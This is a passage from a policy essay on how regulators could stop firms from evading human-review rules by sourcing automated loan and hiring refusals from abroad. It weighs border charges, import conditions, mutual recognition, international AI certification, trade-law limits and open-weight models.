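The charge would apply to each refusal issued to a person in the importing country without genuine review, just as a carbon border charge applies to each tonne of carbon. The obvious rate is what genuine review costs in the importing country, which is €10 in the example. If a company did not prove that a refusal had been reviewed, the regulator would presume that it had not.

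The lender in Lyon would then owe €1 million on its 100,000 foreign refusals. Sending them abroad would cost €13 each, including the charge, compared with €10 for genuine review at home. If a verifier sampled 400 files and judged 300 of the reviews genuine, the charge would fall to €250,000. At half an hour per file and €60 an hour, the check would cost €12,000, which a large supplier would be willing to pay.

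But a charge suits carbon much better than it suits refusals. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever a mill emits it, so a cut in one place can make up for emissions in another. Helping one applicant doesn't make up for harming another, and the woman in Lyon gains nothing when her lender pays the government €10. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns more generally that companies may treat a tax on harmful conduct as permission to continue, or restructure to pay less of it.

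An import condition would therefore be better than a charge. The refusal would have no effect until the lender proved that someone had genuinely reviewed it or arranged a review itself. The lender would still spend about €10, but the money would pay someone to read the applicant's file.

Verification would also be harder than for steel. Customs officers can weigh steel at a port, but a refusal arrives as a database entry, so the lender would have to declare how many decisions it imported. The regulator could compare that number with the applications received and the notices sent. The verifier would need the same logs, samples and test cases as a domestic inspector. Two competent verifiers should get similar figures for a mill's emissions, which depend on its fuel and raw materials, but they could easily disagree about whether a nine-minute review was genuine.

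The supplier might also choose and pay its own verifier, which would give the verifier a reason to be lenient. The regulator could assign verifiers itself and re-examine 20 of every 400 files.

As with steel, companies could avoid the condition by importing something slightly different. If it covered only refusals, a foreign supplier would send a score and leave the lender to refuse the loan. The condition would therefore have to cover scores and rankings that a local company relies on, as the SCHUFA test does. An exemption for small importers would be humane, but the regulator should add up a supplier's decisions across all its customers. Otherwise one foreign supplier could serve ninety small companies, each below the threshold.

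A known weakness of carbon charges is that a foreign steelmaker can pay less without cutting its emissions, by sending its cleanest steel to Europe and selling the rest elsewhere. Similar sorting would be harmless under a human review rule. If a review centre in Manila gave European files to its best reviewers, European applicants would get the review the rule requires.

### Accepting other countries' reviews

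Mutual recognition saves companies from proving the same thing twice. It lets the lender send decisions to another country if that country's law protects the applicant about as well. In the United Nations University article on arbitrage, Marwala favours mutual recognition of core safety standards and "governance passports", which are auditable records of how developers train, test and monitor a model. A passport for human review would also need records of the reviewers' work.

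The carbon rules suggest how to test equivalence. *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* (Haas, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the EU set out how importers can deduct carbon prices paid abroad, and explicitly included Turkey's emissions trading system. The EU also recognized China's carbon market, but only allowances that companies paid for count towards the deduction, according to Caixin's *中国碳市场获欧盟“碳关税”认可 但免费配额不计入抵扣* (2026). By the same logic, a country should earn recognition only for reviews that really happen, not for a law that companies satisfy by having staff sign off on decisions they haven't read.

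The foreign law must also protect people who live abroad. Colorado's Act would not help an applicant in Ghent whom a Denver company ranked for a job in Ghent. British data protection law covers companies established in Britain wherever the person lives, so it would help her if one of those companies had ranked her, though mostly after the decision.

Even close neighbours find it difficult to recognise each other's rules. Silva (2026), in *UK and EU carbon border rules reshape steel trade flows*, quotes an EY adviser who expects differences between the British and European carbon charges to delay mutual exemptions, even if the two sides agree to link their carbon markets. Courts can also withdraw recognition suddenly. In 2015 and again in 2020, the CJEU struck down an arrangement for sending personal data to the United States, leaving thousands of companies looking for another legal basis.

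The table compares the measures for three versions of the lender's arrangement.

| Measure | An affiliate abroad decides | A supplier abroad sends a decisive score | An employee in Lyon signs refusals unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraterritorial scope | Works, because the group has assets in France | Covers the supplier, but fines may go unpaid | No effect |
| Local representative | Adds little | Gives the regulator an address | No effect |
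| Customer liability | Lender answers | Lender answers | Lender already answers, if anyone can prove it |
| Data-export limits | Contract can require review | Contract can require review | No effect |
| Localisation | Blocks it | Blocks it | No effect |
| Import condition | Lender must prove review | Lender must prove review, if the rule covers scores | No effect |
| Mutual recognition | Allows it under an equivalent law | Allows it under an equivalent law | No effect |

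The last column is the reason to be cautious about all of these measures. Even a border measure that worked perfectly would leave relabelling at home as easy as before, so such a measure is worthwhile only where the regulator already checks domestic reviews.

Of the seven, customer liability looks like the best value. A government can enforce it at home, and it is stronger if the customer must also produce records of review for every decision, wherever the reviewer works. Together, these two requirements would achieve most of what an import condition could, without treating foreign decisions differently from domestic ones.

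### Certifying whole countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose a more ambitious form of mutual recognition. A new International AI Organization would certify countries that had adopted minimum international standards and could enforce them, while each country's own regulators would supervise companies. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries. They could also stop exporting specialised chips and other AI inputs to those countries.

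The proposal is modeled on aviation safety oversight. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well countries oversee safety, and the American aviation regulator can bar a country's airlines if their government does not meet the UN agency's standards. This gives airlines a commercial reason to want a competent regulator at home.

Trager and colleagues' most original suggestion is to require members to write the trade restrictions into their own law as a condition of certification. Punishing a country that breaks an agreement usually takes political effort, and each member would rather leave that to the others. With the restrictions already in law, enforcement would happen by default, and a country that wanted to be lenient would have to persuade the others to change the rules.

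The researchers acknowledge several weaknesses. If one large market left, others might follow, leaving a weaker agreement or none. Software is harder to control at a border than physical goods. Powerful countries have different interests, and some might use inspections to learn a rival's technical secrets. A smaller club of like-minded countries could start faster and share information more easily, but would have less legitimacy elsewhere.

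Their evidence that such systems work is mixed. They report that 76% of countries complied with the international recommendations against money laundering in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. They add that trends in money laundering itself are hard to assess, so the figures show that countries changed their laws and institutions but are much weaker evidence that crime fell. Human review rules could have the same problem, because companies can fake formal compliance.

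Trager and colleagues mainly had frontier AI in mind (general models capable enough to threaten public safety), although they say the approach could also address algorithmic bias. Their sample standards require licences for large training runs and data centres, which are expensive and fairly visible. A loan-scoring model needs neither, so to check human review, the organisation would have to inspect how thousands of lenders and employers treat applicants, which is a much larger task.

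Few sources respond directly to the proposal, but other work is relevant to it. CCIA's *Trade Principles Competitive Global AI Market* (2023) objects in general to market restrictions that fragment the AI market, and argues that established local companies often use them to slow foreign competitors. An import ban could be abused in this way. Lancieri expects clubs of countries to face difficulties because their members' interests differ and the stakes are high. Tech Policy Press' *Why Free Trade Agreements Are the Best Bet* points out that global AI principles have no enforcement mechanism or dispute settlement, and favors putting AI rules in trade agreements, which usually have both.

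Later proposals go further towards controlling frontier AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition that would restrict some AI research as well as development, starting with transparency measures and building up to a full agreement. The paper lists countries outside the agreement among the main threats to it. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that nobody has a structured way to judge whether such agreements are enforceable. They propose finding each policy's breaking point, the level of computing power below which it stops working because too many people can break the rules. Policies based on controlling computers have long been past that point for loan and hiring software, since an ordinary office computer can run a scoring model.

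### What trade law allows

The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), a World Trade Organization treaty, limits how countries may treat foreign services, whatever technology the supplier uses. Each country lists the services it has opened to foreigners, and at least 77 have opened data processing. That commitment probably does not cover every decision a computer makes, because the more specific service category normally prevails. A machine's decision on an insurance claim is an insurance service, and many countries have opened insurance only to companies with a local office.

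If a country has made a commitment, a ban on foreign automated decisions could count as a quota of zero, which the treaty forbids. A rule that burdened foreign suppliers more than similar domestic ones could also break the duty of equal treatment. The country could defend itself on grounds such as privacy, public order or public morals, but it would have to show the measure was necessary. The other side could rebut that defence by identifying a reasonable alternative that restricted trade less.

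A human-review rule does well on this test because it is milder than a ban. If a country banned automated insurance decisions outright, its opponents could cite Germany, which allows them but requires insurers to offer human review of refusals. The risk is uneven enforcement. If France demanded logs from a supplier in Singapore but ignored reviewers in Lyon who signed off on decisions without reading them, Singapore would have good grounds to complain.

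Trager and colleagues argue that the import and export restrictions they propose would be lawful at first sight, relying partly on the treaties' exceptions for safety and national security. Those arguments are plausible for an AI model that could help design a weapon, but they would be hard to apply to a loan refusal.

Newer trade agreements restrict localisation more directly. The 2020 agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada generally bars them from requiring companies to use local computers as a condition of doing business. For financial services, the ban applies only while regulators have immediate and continuing access to the data they need. The agreement also bars governments from demanding a program's source code as a condition of import, though a regulator can require it for a specific investigation. The EU's agreement with Britain has similar clauses on local computers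 and source code.

These clauses leave room for a rule based on records. A regulator does not need the source code to find out which documents a reviewer opened, and if it can obtain the logs, the server can be in another country. The American court in the UnitedHealth case similarly ordered the company to produce documents about its staff but not the tool's code.

### Pressure from the United States

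Politics may limit these measures more than law does. The World Trade Organization's appeal body has had too few judges to hear new cases since December 2019, so a large country can often ignore a ruling or retaliate without one.

In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum that threatened tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes, fines and regulations aimed at American companies. In a joint statement that August, the EU and the United States committed to address "unjustified digital trade barriers" and not to impose customs duties on electronic transmissions. A charge on each decision sent from abroad would closely resemble such a duty. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies, and named SAP, Spotify and DHL among the possible targets.

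Those disputes concerned digital taxes, competition law and online content, and human review was not prominent in them. But the potential cost of tariffs could make the EU hesitate. It exported goods worth more than €500 billion to the United States in 2024, so one extra percentage point of tariffs would cost over €5 billion a year if trade did not change. That would pay for 500 million reviews at €10 each. A government might reasonably accept some leakage to avoid such a tariff.

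The risk of retaliation also depends on the form of the measure. A rule that a Belgian employer must keep records of its own hiring is ordinary domestic law, even if the employer uses American software. A border charge or an import ban is much more likely to provoke retaliation.

### When the company runs the model itself

A company may not need a foreign supplier, because it can run an open-weight model on its own computers. The developer of such a model publishes its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, for anyone to download. No decision crosses a border, so an import condition would not apply. Trager's import ban would have to block the weights themselves, which thousands of people may already have copied.

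Rules that rely on cloud companies have the same gap. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI while people are using it, and rates 15 as already supported by commercial technology. But these ratings assume a large commercial provider, and the mechanisms that depend on one are less effective when a company hosts an open-weight model itself. The company can also retrain the model to remove built-in restrictions.

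A lender would lose little by using a downloadable model, even one much less capable than the best closed models, because lenders were scoring borrowers by computer long before modern AI existed.

Rules on deployers still apply in full, because they attach to the decision. If the lender in Lyon runs a downloaded model on its own servers, it is still deciding about a French applicant in France, so Article 22 of the GDPR and the credit directive protect her regardless of who wrote the software. If the lender builds a credit-scoring system on the model and uses it under its own name, it would probably also become the system's provider under the AI Act and, from December 2027, have to design the human oversight itself.

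The regulator loses a source of evidence, because there is no supplier to question, no contract to read and no customer list to search. It has to start from the decisions, as the Austrian authority did in the energy supplier's case. A lender that delayed its refusals to make it look as if a person had made them would be harder to catch, but it would still have to produce a reviewer who could explain them.
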